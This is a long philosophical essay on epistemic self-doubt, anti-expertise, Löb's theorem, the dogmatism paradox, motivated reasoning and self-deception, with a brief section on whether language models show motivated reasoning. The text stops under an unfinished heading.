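The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did." The sentence isn't a contradiction, because the speaker could have gone and forgotten. It is absurd only as a statement of what the speaker believes now. Someone else could sensibly say the same of him, and he could say it of his own past beliefs.

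The same limit explains how the author can be modest about her book. Her preface admits only that at least one of the book's claims is false although she believes it. She can sensibly believe this, even though she cannot sensibly believe "claim 37 is false, but I believe it", or the same about any other particular claim.

An anti-expert is someone whose opinions are reliably wrong. The philosopher Roy Sorensen defined the term precisely for a single claim p. An agent is an anti-expert about p if either she believes p and p is false, or she doesn't believe p and p is true. He showed that a consistent agent who knows what she believes cannot believe this about herself. If she believes p and knows that she believes it, those two beliefs rule out both halves of the definition. If she doesn't believe p, she knows that too, so thinking she is an anti-expert about p would commit her to believing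 p, which contradicts the assumption that she doesn't.

Other people can easily believe it about her. The medieval philosopher John Buridan's example was the sentence "You do not believe this sentence", which is false if you believe it and true if you don't. Someone else who knows whether you believe it can therefore tell whether it is true, but you can't use the same reasoning to form a correct belief about it.

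*I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (Egan and Elga, 2005) extends Sorensen's result to degrees of belief and to agents with good but imperfect knowledge of what they believe. It distinguishes unreliable faculties, like a compass that points in random directions, from anti-reliable ones, which tend to be systematically wrong, like a compass that points south. In one example, a geologist concludes from Professor Z's record that Z is an anti-expert about geology, then finds out that she is Professor Z. Egan and Elga say that she should change her opinions about geology until she is no longer an anti-expert.

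Several philosophers object that someone could have such strong evidence of her own incompetence that she ought to believe she is incompetent, even if that makes her beliefs incoherent. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues that real people are sometimes more rational for counting themselves as anti-experts. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, since the proofs concern agents who are coherent and know their own minds well, and most people don't fully meet either condition.

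### Roush's trilemma

Much milder self-doubt runs into a similar problem. The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on epistemic self-doubt, calls the following statement "I'm not perfect":

P((P(q) > 0.99 and not-q) or (P(q) < 0.01 and q)) > 0.05

For example, q could be a doctor's diagnosis. As the embolism example showed, the statement cannot be true of a coherent doctor whose credence in q is above 0.99 and who knows her own credence perfectly.

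Imperfect self-knowledge helps only a little. Let e be her credence that her own credence in q is below 0.01. The first possibility requires q to be false, and her credence in that is less than 0.01. The total is therefore less than 0.01 + e, so it can exceed 0.05 only if e is more than 0.04. She would have to think there was more than a 4% chance that she almost completely disbelieves a diagnosis she is in fact almost certain of.

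Roush concludes that an agent with evidence of her own unreliability has three options, each with a problem. She can attribute unreliability to herself, which gives her a reason to revise her belief but makes her incoherent. She can revise her belief without attributing unreliability to herself, which keeps her coherent but leaves her with no reason for the revision. Or she can do neither, which means ignoring the evidence.

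Egan and Elga might answer with their example of a teacher whose memory is getting worse. He believes that a student is called Sarah and then hears someone call her Kate. This should lower his confidence more if he has already taken his poor memory into account. Suppose that he would be nine times as likely to hear "Kate" if her name were not Sarah as he would be if it were. By Bayes' rule, a credence of 0.99 in "Sarah" falls only to 0.92, but a credence of 0.90 falls to 0.50. Roush replies that this leaves out the step that needs explaining, which is how the news about his memory should lower his credence from 0.99 to 0.90.

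Egan and Elga also say that the agent should conclude only that she *has been* an anti-expert. Roush objects that a belief about her past self gives her present self no reason to change. This objection seems too strong. A tired doctor may believe now that her patient has an embolism because she diagnosed one an hour ago. If she learns that such diagnoses are right 60% of the time, her diagnosis becomes weaker evidence for the embolism, and she can lower her credence without ever thinking that her new credence is wrong. However, between learning this and lowering her credence, she does hold a belief that she thinks is too confident. Roush finds it odd to call her irrational at that moment, when it would seem irrational *not* to doubt herself. If she stayed in that state, she would be epistemically akratic.

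### Conceited and peculiar reasoners

In *Forever Undecided* (1987), the logician Raymond Smullyan studied the limits of self-trust through puzzles about an imaginary island. Every native is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. A visitor who believes these rules meets a native who tells her, "You will never believe that I am a knight." She concludes that he is a knight if and only if she will never believe that he is one.

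Smullyan calls a reasoner conceited if, for every proposition, she believes that if she ever believes it, then it is true. A conceited visitor reasons that if the native were a knave, his statement would be false, so she would come to believe that he was a knight. Because she assumes she is never wrong, she infers that he would then be a knight. He can't be both, so she concludes that he is a knight.

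She now believes that he is a knight. Since knights tell the truth, she also believes what he told her, so she believes that she doesn't believe he is a knight. Smullyan calls such a reasoner peculiar, meaning that she believes something and also believes that she doesn't believe it. In effect, she believes one of Moore's absurd sentences. Her beliefs about the native are not logically inconsistent, but her belief about her own mind is false. If the rules of the island really hold, the native is a knave and she is wrong about him too. She would have avoided these errors if she had been less sure of herself.

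### Trusting one's own consistency

Believing that one is consistent is much more modest than believing that one is never wrong. But it is fatal for a visitor who knows enough about her own reasoning. Smullyan calls her a reasoner of type 4, and she meets these conditions:

- She eventually believes every tautology, and if she believes p and "if p then q", she eventually believes q.
- She knows that she draws conclusions in this way.
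- Whenever she believes something, she believes that she believes it.
- She knows this about herself as well.

Suppose she also believes some proposition of the form "k is true if and only if I will never believe k". The native's remark supplies one, with k as "he is a knight". If she believes that she is and will remain consistent, she can reason as follows:

1. If I ever believe that he is a knight, I will believe what he told me, so I will believe that I don't believe it.
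2. If I ever believe that he is a knight, I will also believe that I do believe it.
3. So if I ever believe that he is a knight, I will be inconsistent.
4. I will never be inconsistent, so I will never believe that he is a knight.
5. That is just what he told me, so he is a knight.

At the last step she comes to believe that he is a knight, and so she believes that she believes it. But at step 4 she concluded that she would never believe it. Her beliefs are now inconsistent, and because she draws every logical conclusion from them, she will eventually believe every proposition.

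A reasoner of type 4 can safely believe in her own consistency if she believes no proposition like k. The visitor could protect herself by refusing to believe the rules of the island. A formal system of arithmetic cannot avoid such a proposition, because Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that the system proves equivalent to "G is not provable in this system". Replacing "believes" with "proves" throughout turns the argument into a form of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, according to which a consistent system that meets these conditions cannot prove its own consistency. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives a similar proof. If the system could prove its own consistency, it could then prove G, which no consistent system of this kind can do.

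Mathematicians can prove the consistency of arithmetic by methods from outside it, so the theorem does not imply that arithmetic is doubtful or that nobody can know it is consistent. Smullyan calls that reading "sheer nonsense". Even if a system could prove its own consistency, the proof would not be a reason to trust the system, because an inconsistent system of this kind can prove anything, including its own consistency. Smullyan compares relying on such a proof to trusting someone because he says he always tells the truth.

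### Löb's theorem

The mathematician M. H. Löb proved a more general result, which applies to trust in a single belief. In Smullyan's version, a reasoner of type 4 comes to the island hoping to cure her rheumatism. Her doctor has told her that if she believes the cure will work, it will, and she trusts him. She has no other evidence that it will work and doesn't know whether she will ever believe that it will. A native then tells her that if she ever believes he is a knight, the cure will work. She reasons:

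1. If I ever believe that he is a knight, I will believe what he told me, and I will also believe that I believe he is a knight. From these I will conclude that the cure will work.
2. If I believe that the cure will work, it will. So if I ever believe that he is a knight, the cure will work.
3. That is what he told me, so he is a knight.
4. I now believe that he is a knight, so the cure will work.

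She ends up believing that the cure will work. The same argument applies to any claim p. If a reasoner of type 4 believes "if I believe p, then p is true", and also believes, for some proposition k, that "k is true if and only if my believing k would imply p", then she will believe p, whether or not p is true.

If p is a contradiction, "if I believe p, then p is true" amounts to "I will never believe a contradiction", so Gödel's result is a special case of Löb's. On an island where, for every claim, some native makes the matching remark, a conceited reasoner of type 4 would come to believe every claim. A consistent reasoner there can believe in advance that "if I believe p, then p is true" only if she will come to believe p anyway.

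### Trusting oneself to a degree

These proofs work only if the visitor trusts her own reasoning completely. Suppose "believes" means "is certain of", and she is only 99% sure that she will never be certain of a contradiction. She can still follow the argument as far as step 3, which makes her at least 99% sure that she will never be certain the native is a knight, and therefore at least 99% sure that he is one. Because she isn't certain, what he told her is true and no contradiction follows. Löb's argument fails too, because its last step requires her to be certain that the native is a knight.

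The native could make things harder by telling her that her credence that he is a knight will always be below 0.95. If she knows her own credence perfectly, no credence is stable. If it is 0.95 or more, she knows he lied, so it should be 0. If it is below 0.95 and she knows it will stay there, she knows he told the truth, so it should be 1. But if she is slightly unsure what her credence is, she can settle at 0.949, as long as she is also 94.9% sure that it is and will remain below 0.95. She can then be coherent and very confident in her own reasoning.

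Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, thinks that even an ideally rational agent should have some uncertainty of this kind. He considers a principle of self-respect on which an agent's credence in A, given that her credence in A is n, should be n:

P(A | P(A) = n) = n

If an agent is coherent and knows her own credences perfectly, then her credence in A, on the supposition that her credence in A is n, is also n. She is already certain what her credence is, so supposing that it is n tells her nothing new and leaves it unchanged, and because she is right about it, it is n. But Christensen argues that she shouldn't be certain. Agents can be wrong about their own credences, and even an ideally rational agent would need evidence that she was not making this mistake. No evidence could justify complete certainty, so being certain would itself be a form of overconfidence.

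He also gives a case in which self-respect seems wrong. Suppose psychologists tell him that, like millions of other people, he probably has a hidden credence of about 0.0001 that he is the Messiah. Even if he has that credence, the chance that he is the Messiah must be less than one in a million. He should therefore think this credence, if he has it, is too high.

A bookmaker can exploit someone who violates the principle. Suppose an agent's credence in A is 0.1 on the condition that her credence in A is 0.5, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that it is 0.5. She will regard each of these bets as fair:

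- She wins £0.80 if her credence in A is 0.5 and loses £0.20 if it isn't.
- If her credence is 0.5, she loses £9 if A is true and wins £1 if it is false. Otherwise the bet is off.
- If her credence is 0.5, the bookmaker also offers her a bet that wins £5 if A is true and loses £5 if it is false.

If her credence is not 0.5, she loses £0.20 on the first bet and the others don't apply. If it is 0.5, she loses £3.20 whether A is true or false.

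Christensen denies that this shows she is irrational. In an ordinary Dutch book, the bets lose money in every possible situation. Here the bookmaker has to know her credence before he decides whether to offer the third bet. If she held all three bets, and A was true and her credence was not 0.5, she would make £4.80. She loses only because the bookmaker knows her credence, and she can rationally be less sure of it than he is.

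## Rejecting evidence against what one believes

Someone who trusts her own beliefs too much may use them to dismiss any evidence that contradicts them. She can do this even if she has no preference about which answer is right. The philosopher Saul Kripke found an argument that seems to show that anyone who knows something is entitled to ignore all evidence against it.

### The dogmatism paradox

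Kripke presented the argument in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972, and Gilbert Harman published a version of it the following year. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Roy Sorensen, a woman remembers where she parked her car. Doug, a reliable colleague, then tells her that he saw a truck tow away a car just like hers. Sharon and Spectre, in *Dogmatism Repuzzled*, set out the premises she could use to dismiss his report:

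1. I know that my car is in the car park.
2. I know that if my car is there, any evidence that it isn't is misleading, because it supports something false.
3. If I know one thing and correctly deduce another from it, I know the second thing too.
4. So I know that any evidence that my car isn't there is misleading.
5. Doug's report is evidence that my car isn't there.
6. So I know that Doug's report is misleading, and I can ignore it.

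The same reasoning would let her dismiss a phone call from the towing company, and even the sight of her empty parking space.

Harman replied that getting new evidence can change what a person knows. Before Doug speaks, she knows where her car is, and step 4 is true. After he speaks, she may no longer know where it is, in which case she no longer knows that his report is misleading.

Sorensen adds that step 4 gives her only "junk knowledge". She knows that if Doug reports a towing, his report is misleading. But if he does report one, she should give up this conditional rather than conclude that his report is misleading. Similarly, someone who says "If Mary comes to the party, I'll dance in the street with my underwear on my head" is sure that Mary won't come, and will take back the statement if she does.

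Suppose the woman is 99% sure that her car is there. Doug would report a towing 90% of the time if there had been one, and 0.1% of the time if there hadn't. The chance that he will correctly report a towing is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, so she can be 99.1% sure that he will either report nothing or be wrong. But if he does report a towing, her credence that the car is still there should fall to

(0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 0.10.

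She should then be only 10% sure that his report is misleading. Almost all her confidence in the conditional came from expecting Doug to report nothing.

Sharon and Spectre think these answers come too late, because the problem arises before Doug speaks. They find it implausible that she could already know that all contrary evidence is misleading just because she knows where she parked. They also discuss John Hawthorne's example of a football fan who reads in *The Times* that Manchester United won. *The Guardian*, which is equally reliable, has printed a different result, but he hasn't seen it. The same reasoning implies that he knows that if the two papers disagree, *The Guardian* is wrong. Few people would say that he knows this, and Sharon and Spectre take such cases as a challenge to premise 3.

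The example is less puzzling if we describe the fan's beliefs as credences, or degrees of confidence. The fan can be very sure that the papers agree and also think that, if they disagree, each is as likely as the other to be wrong. Borges (2015) rejects Kripke's published argument but keeps its demanding assumption that knowing something requires ruling out every possibility incompatible with it.

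### Avoiding evidence and discarding weak evidence

Kripke noted that Harman's answer doesn't stop a dogmatist who avoids contrary evidence before it can change what she knows. Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, quotes the philosopher C. S. Peirce's story of a friend who begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. The friend said that Peirce was no expert, so bad arguments might deceive him, and that Peirce didn't want to believe something false.

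In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good showed that gathering evidence maximises expected value if it takes almost no money, time or effort. Bob Beddor (2019) builds on this to argue that it is irrational even to intend to avoid contrary evidence. The friend's worry is partly justified, because Good's result assumes that people use evidence properly, and the friend doubts that Peirce would. But if Peirce is so bad at judging arguments about trade, he should also be less sure that free trade is right.

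Harman's answer doesn't cover evidence that is too weak to destroy knowledge, either. Suppose a gambler thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a coin has two heads, and is otherwise sure it is fair. If it lands heads ten times in a row, she may still know it is fair, and the dogmatist would let her ignore the result. But those ten heads should raise her suspicion to about one in a thousand, and ten more should raise it to about 51%. If she dismisses every run of ten, her suspicion will never grow, however many times the coin lands heads.

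Scientists sometimes discard data because of what the rest of the data suggest. Robert Millikan, who won a Nobel Prize in 1923 partly for measuring the charge of the electron, discounted some of his droplets because their values were too far from the others. In 1978 the physicist Gerald Holton went through Millikan's notebooks and was shocked by how much contrary data he had left out. Rachel Fraser (2022) thinks that purifying data like this is viciously circular. A defender might compare Millikan to someone who finds that most of the pieces in a box form a complete jigsaw puzzle and puts the rest aside. This defence is much stronger if the experimenter can identify something wrong with a droplet besides its value.

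### When to blame the source

A surprising report can be a good reason to trust its source less. Suppose a doctor is 99% sure that a patient has an embolism and 80% sure that the hospital's scanner works. A working scanner is right 95% of the time and a broken one half the time. The scan shows no embolism. A working scanner would give this result with probability

0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.059,

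and a broken one with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule, her credence that the scanner works should fall to

(0.8 × 0.059) / (0.8 × 0.059 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.32.

Her credence in the embolism should fall too, from 0.99 to 0.94. She is right to suspect the machine, but staying at 0.99 would be dogmatic.

If she had started at 50%, the same scan would have left her trust in the scanner at 80% and lowered her credence in the embolism to 14%. So if 99% was more than her evidence supported, she will also distrust the scanner too much, even though she updates correctly.

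Kelly argues that the order in which evidence arrives should not affect what it is reasonable to believe. But if a dogmatist consults two equally reliable experts who disagree, she believes whichever she asked first.

A doctor who follows Bayes' rule doesn't have this problem. Suppose she is 50% sure that a patient has an embolism. One scanner finds an embolism, which makes her 86% sure, and then a second scanner of the same kind finds none. The second result lowers her trust in both scanners. She ends at 50%, with 58% trust in each scanner, whichever scan came first.

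### Looking harder for flaws

According to Kelly, people in experiments usually pay more attention to evidence against their beliefs than to evidence that supports them. In two experiments, Edwards and Smith (1996, *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*) found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute those arguments and judged them to be weaker.

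Kelly thinks it can be legitimate to reject evidence against what one believes. He imagines Socrates arguing that the soul is immortal, which his friend Cebes doesn't believe. If Cebes reasons that the argument must be flawed because its conclusion is false, he is a dogmatist. But suppose his disbelief makes him check the argument closely, and he finds that Socrates has used a word in two senses. Cebes now has a good reason to reject the argument, and it would be just as good if someone who believed in immortality had found it.

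People also look harder for other explanations of unwelcome facts. Suppose a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour. Someone who believes the death penalty deters murder is likely to accept the figures as support. A sceptic is more likely to wonder what else could explain them, and if she finds a plausible alternative, she should change her view less in response to the figures. The two can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same data, because one knows of an explanation that the other hasn't thought of.

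Scientists similarly put more effort into explaining anomalies than into examining results their theories already explain, and Kelly doubts that this is unreasonable. But it gives existing beliefs an advantage, and he thinks people who know this should be less confident in the beliefs that have probably benefited. He compares them to someone whose information about a man called Leopold all comes from a friend who passes on only the bad stories. That person can reasonably think badly of Leopold until they learn that the friend has been selective.

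Kelly doesn't say how large the correction should be. A person may find it easier to ask what they would have said about the same study if it had found the opposite.

### When rejection is motivated

A person in motivated denial rejects or avoids evidence because she doesn't want its conclusion to be true. The test is whether she would have treated equally strong evidence differently if she had been just as sure of her belief but hadn't cared whether it was true. The same test applies when the unwelcome evidence is a warning about her own reliability.

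Wanting an argument to be wrong can also lead someone to find a real flaw in it. The philosopher Robert Nozick said that he wanted to refute arguments against knowledge and free will because he valued having both. As Kelly points out, if Nozick found a mistake in such an argument, his reason for rejecting it was as good as anyone's.

In 1987 the psychologist Ziva Kunda asked 75 women and 86 men to read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than light ones. When Kunda described the danger as modest, the difference between the two groups of women disappeared.

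The women's habits were not randomly assigned, so they could have differed in their prior beliefs about caffeine. But that alone would not easily explain why the difference in their reactions to the article depended on how serious the danger was. Mele (1997) suggests in *Real self-deception* that the heavy consumers may have looked harder for faults in the article or read it less carefully, and points out that they could have done either without intending to protect a belief.

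### Self-deception

Philosophers disagree about whether people who deceive themselves must know the truth at some level. Donald Davidson argued in *Deception and Division* (1985) that they must at least believe it. On his account, self-deceivers have evidence that makes them think something is probably true. Because they think so, they intentionally act to make themselves believe the opposite, for example by turning away from the evidence. They then hold both beliefs at once.

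It is hard to see how anyone could believe both that his wife is faithful and that she isn't, or how he could fall for a trick he knows he is playing on himself. Davidson replied that the self-deceiver's mind is "not wholly integrated" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*). The man can hold both beliefs if he keeps them apart, without ever believing that his wife both is and isn't faithful.

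Mele thinks that most self-deception requires neither an intention to deceive nor a hidden true belief. In his view, four conditions are together enough for someone to deceive himself in acquiring a belief:

- The belief is false.
- He treats the relevant data in a way that his motives have biased.
- This treatment causes the belief in a normal way.
- The data he has support the opposite belief better.

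The last condition isn't always necessary. A person may search so selectively that the evidence he has really does favour his false belief, although he could easily have found better evidence against it.

Mele gives the example of Sam, who has long had good reason to believe that his wife Sally would never have an affair. Lately she has been coming home late about twice a week and finding excuses to go out after dinner. A close friend tells Sam that she has been going to a theatre and a bar with a Mr Jones. Sam reasons that if she were having an affair she would hide it, so the public meetings must be innocent. He asks her for an explanation and accepts it, although she is in fact having an affair.

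On Davidson's account, Sam deceives himself only if he believes that Sally is probably unfaithful, or that he ought to believe it, and this leads him to change his mind on purpose. On Mele's, it is enough that his wish for her to be faithful distorts how he reads the evidence. (Mele's conditions are for acquiring a belief, but he thinks people can also deceive themselves in keeping one.)

Suppose Sam starts avoiding the theatre on exactly the nights when Sally is out. A suspicion that she is unfaithful would be enough to explain this, even though it looks like a sign that he secretly knows. Mele counts someone as believing a claim if his credence in it is above 0.5, so Sam could believe that Sally is faithful and still think there is a 30% chance that she isn't.

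Psychologists have tried to show that people do hold both beliefs. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackheim found that some people who failed to recognise recordings of their own voice still had the bodily reactions that usually accompany recognition. Mele replies that a bodily reaction isn't necessarily a belief, and that another team found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances.

In another experiment, George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked people to keep a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear. They then told some that a higher tolerance indicated a healthy heart, and others that a lower tolerance did. In a second trial, people tended to shift their tolerance in the direction they had been told was healthy, but most denied trying to. Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of those who denied it also unconsciously believed that they had tried. Mele answers that people can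 act on a motive without believing, at any level, that they are doing so.

Critics of Mele ask why people don't deceive themselves whenever they badly want something to be true. A driver who hears frightening noises from his brakes on a steep road wants them to be fine, but he is unlikely to conclude that they are. The encyclopedia article *Self-Deception* describes a possible answer, which is that people mainly try to avoid the mistake that would be worst for them. The driver could die if he wrongly trusted his brakes, while Sam may most fear wrongly accusing Sally.

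If falsely accusing his partner of an affair would be nine times as bad for Sam as missing a real one, he should accuse her only if he is more than 90% sure. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to do, but it doesn't justify thinking an affair is unlikely when the evidence makes it 70% likely. If the stakes change how he reads the evidence, and not just what he does about it, his reasoning is biased even though he never intended to deceive himself.

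Mele's account fits Sam better, because nothing in the story requires a hidden belief. But people can also deceive themselves on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes an official who destroys the records of his illegal acts and forges new ones, expecting to forget what he has done. A year later he reads the forgeries and believes that he is innocent. He intended to deceive himself, but he never believed in his guilt and his innocence at the same time.

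### Wishful thinking and avoiding information

Wishful thinking is believing something because one wants it to be true, and a person can do it without having strong evidence against the belief. If Sam had married Sally after a week and assumed she would always be faithful, he would have been a wishful thinker. He is in denial once he has the friend's report and explains it away because he can't bear what it suggests. The boundary isn't sharp, and Mele thinks the difference depends partly on how much contrary evidence the person has.

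Avoiding information is a form of denial only if the person does it to protect a belief. A woman with a 50% chance of having inherited an incurable disease may refuse a genetic test because she would rather not live with a bad result. She is not in denial if she still thinks her chance is 50% and plans accordingly, but she is if she refuses the test so that she can keep believing she is healthy.

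### Mixed evidence about the death penalty

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper ran the best-known experiment on how people treat evidence they disagree with, published in 1979 as *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. They chose 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty, all with firm views, from 151 Stanford undergraduates. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it didn't. The students used scales from −8 to 8 to rate how well each study had been done and how far their own attitudes had moved.

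| Average answer | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Change in attitude to the death penalty after both | 1.5 | −1.7 |

Each group preferred the study that agreed with it and said that the mixed evidence had strengthened its view.

Prior belief could explain the difference in ratings without any motive. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and each study is as likely to be reliable as one of the hospital scanners. After reading both, she should have 76% trust in the study that agrees with her and 41% in the other. She should still be 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, because the two results cancel out.

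Lord, Ross and Lepper themselves saw nothing wrong with trusting a study more because it fits a well-supported belief. Kelly objects that this makes people's conclusions depend on which evidence they saw first. But the order need not matter as long as people also reconsider their earlier evidence, as the example of the two scanners shows.

The reported change in attitude is harder to explain in this way, but *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that people with certain background beliefs can rationally move further apart after seeing the same evidence. Suppose a politician refuses to comment on an accusation. A voter who thinks honest people ignore gossip may become more confident that the politician is innocent, while a voter who thinks innocent people defend themselves may become more confident that he is guilty.

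Dorst replies in *Rational Polarization* that *predictable* polarisation can't be rational under standard Bayesian models. These models require a person's current credence to equal the credence she expects to have, on average, after seeing the evidence. If she is 80% sure now and expects to be 90% sure on average after reading a mixed set of studies, she should already be 90% sure. Dorst still thinks predictable polarisation can be rational, so he rejects some of the standard assumptions.

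It is also doubtful that the students' attitudes moved apart. The students estimated their own change, and no comparison group read different evidence. In a 2014 online repeat of the procedure, 118 people gave the same pattern of ratings and also said they had become more extreme. But the researchers had randomly assigned other participants different combinations of studies, and comparing the groups showed that supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they read. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) also found that mixed evidence made some people more extreme, but not often.

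The experiment is therefore good evidence that people rate agreeable studies more highly, and poor evidence that contrary facts usually backfire.

### Good and bad news about oneself

Economists have tested for motivated reasoning by giving people good or bad news about themselves, with a known reliability, and comparing their reactions with Bayes' rule. If someone is 50% sure that she scored in the top half on a test and gets a message about it that is right 75% of the time, she should become 75% sure after good news and 25% sure after bad news. Moving to 70% after good news but only to 40% after bad news would be asymmetric updating.

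Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, ranked people by intelligence and by attractiveness and gave them information about their rank. People followed Bayes' rule fairly closely after good news, but after bad news they paid too little attention to how strong the evidence was and became averse to learning more. Neither difference appeared in a neutral control task.

In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Möbius, Niederle, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) gave 656 undergraduates noisy feedback on their performance on an IQ test. The students changed their beliefs too little after both good and bad news, but gave more weight to the good news. These biases were much weaker when the feedback wasn't about the students themselves.

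Coutts (2019), in *Good News and Bad News Are Still News*, came to a different conclusion after comparing questions about people's own performance, questions on which they stood to gain money, and questions where they had no reason to prefer either answer. People updated too little and asymmetrically in all three cases. Because the asymmetry also appeared when people had no preferred answer, it is poor evidence of wishful reasoning.

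The conflict is hard to resolve, partly because people apply Bayes' rule badly even to neutral questions. A study of this kind has to separate the effect of motive from ordinary errors in combining probabilities, and those errors may differ between tasks.

### A test that needs no arithmetic

*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2024) avoids much of this problem with a design in which the message should not change people's trust in its source. Participants first answer a factual question on a politically charged subject with their median guess, the number they think the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. They then receive a message telling them either that the answer is above their guess or that it is below. The message is equally likely to come from a source that is always right or one that is always wrong, and participants judge how likely it is to have come from the truthful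 one.

Let q be a participant's credence that the answer is above her guess. If the message says "above", Bayes' rule gives

P(truthful source | "above") = (½ × q) / (½ × q + ½ × (1 − q)) = q.

Because her guess is her median, q is ½, so she should be 50% sure that the source is truthful whether the message says "above" or "below". If she trusts the message more when it suits her politics, her prior belief about the number can't be the reason.

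Thaler found that people's politics biased their judgements in this way on seven subjects: gun laws, climate change, crime, immigration, gender, racial discrimination and income mobility. This is better evidence of motivated reasoning than the death penalty experiment, where people's prior beliefs alone could have produced the same ratings.

The design depends on people reporting their true medians. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 60% chance that the answer is above the number she gives, perhaps because she chose a moderate number to seem reasonable. She should then be 60% sure that a message saying "above" is truthful. If people tend to shift their guesses away from the answers their party would like, they will appear to be engaging in motivated reasoning when they aren't. Thaler also infers from people's politics which answer they want, and some may not care.

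Intelligence doesn't reliably protect people from motivated reasoning. *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026) reports that people with higher cognitive ability were better at judging news, including news that contradicted their own positions. But they showed more motivated reasoning on some topics, and the effect seemed strongest on complex ones. Overconfident people also responded less to new information.

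### Dogmatism and insight into one's own errors

*Why metacognition matters in politically contested domains* (Fischer and Fleming, 2024) reviews research on whether people who are bad at noticing their own mistakes also hold more rigid political views. Some of the studies measure this ability with questions unrelated to politics, such as which way a set of dots is moving.

In one such task, people who were very confident in their first judgement gave extra weight to evidence that confirmed it and none to evidence that contradicted it. They had no personal stake in the dots, so overconfidence can make people reject evidence even when they have no motive to do so.

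Other studies have found that people with more rigid political beliefs tend to have less of this insight, and that more dogmatic people are less likely to look for further information when they feel unsure. In one study, climate sceptics had poorer insight into their performance on an unrelated perceptual task, and were less likely to change their views on climate when they saw evidence against those views.

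Research has generally found that Democrats and Republicans differ little in how well they know when they have spotted misinformation. But one study found that Republicans had less insight than Democrats when the information contradicted their political views.

People also know less about the limits of their knowledge on climate change than on ordinary science. Recent evidence suggests that this is more because they are not sure enough of true claims than because they are too sure of false ones.

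Fischer and Fleming stress that these effects tend to be small, and it is unclear whether training can improve people's insight. Most of the findings are correlations, so they don't show that poor insight makes people dogmatic. Someone who spends years defending a position may also lose the habit of noticing mistakes.

### Can a language model be motivated?

Whether an AI system can be in motivated denial depends on what counts as a motive. If a motive has to be a felt wish, nobody knows how to test a language model for one. If a motive is any preference for a conclusion that changes how a system treats evidence, researchers can test for it by keeping the evidence the same and changing which conclusion the system has reason to favour.

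In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond, Spiro and colleagues (2025) told eight models to adopt various political and social identities, then asked them to judge news headlines and interpret scientific data. Models with a political identity were up to 90% more likely to read data on gun control correctly when the right answer suited that identity. Instructions meant to reduce the bias mostly failed.

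This shows that a model can reproduce motivated reasoning, but not that it has motives of its own. The researchers had assigned the models personas, and a model that imitates a partisan well will also imitate the partisan's mistakes.

Kumaran and colleagues gave their models no such role, and the models' extra confidence in answers they had chosen resembles a person defending her own decision. But a model could have this extra confidence without preferring any particular answer, for example if it has learned from human writing that people usually stick to what they have said. The models also gave too much weight to criticism, which one would not expect if they were protecting their answers.

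AI agents that pass over evidence in their own records may simply have failed to use it, rather than denied it. A version of Thaler's test could provide better evidence of denial. Researchers would first need to establish, from a model's choices in other tasks, that it favours one outcome. They could then check whether the model trusts a message more when it supports that outcome, using messages that give no reason to trust their source more or less.

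## Keeping a belief one judges to be unjustified

Someone who hears that her reasoning may be faulty can agree that she has probably reasoned badly, rather than deny it, and still keep her conclusion. Philosophers disagree about whether she can be rational, and those who say she can't be also disagree about what she should give up.

### The pilot's fuel

A pilot works out during a flight that she has enough fuel to reach an airport fifty miles beyond her planned destination. She then sees from her altimeter that she is at 10,500 feet. Above 10,000 feet, pilots risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs their judgement and that they rarely notice when it begins. Christensen (2021) credits this example to Adam Elga and gives more ordinary ones in *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, such as a father who learns that he is biased towards his own children and so probably overrates what they achieve.

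The altimeter reading is higher-order evidence because it bears on how well the pilot calculated, not on how much fuel is in the tank. If she saw fuel leaking, she would have ordinary counterevidence.

What philosophers call undercutting evidence weakens the support that a person's reasons give her conclusion, without counting against the conclusion itself. Suppose a wall looks red to someone, and she then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. The wall may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a good reason to think so.

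The altimeter reading is similar, but the lamp matters to everyone who looks at the wall, whereas the altitude, like the doctor's lack of sleep, casts doubt on only one person's reasoning. Someone who learns about the lamp can say that she reasoned properly before she knew about it, but the pilot has to wonder whether she ever did. The philosopher Joshua DiPaolo adds that the lamp gives nobody a reason to doubt a belief that the wall is *not* red, while the pilot would have had the same reason to doubt her conclusion if she had concluded that she was short of fuel.

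Sophie Horowitz and Miriam Schoenfield point out that a perfect reasoner would become less accurate by heeding such warnings. Suppose most pilots at this altitude get the sum right half the time, but one pilot always gets it right. Whenever she sees the altimeter and lowers her confidence from 99% to 50%, she becomes less accurate. This doesn't justify a real pilot in ignoring the altimeter, because she doesn't know that she is the exception.

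### Four verdicts

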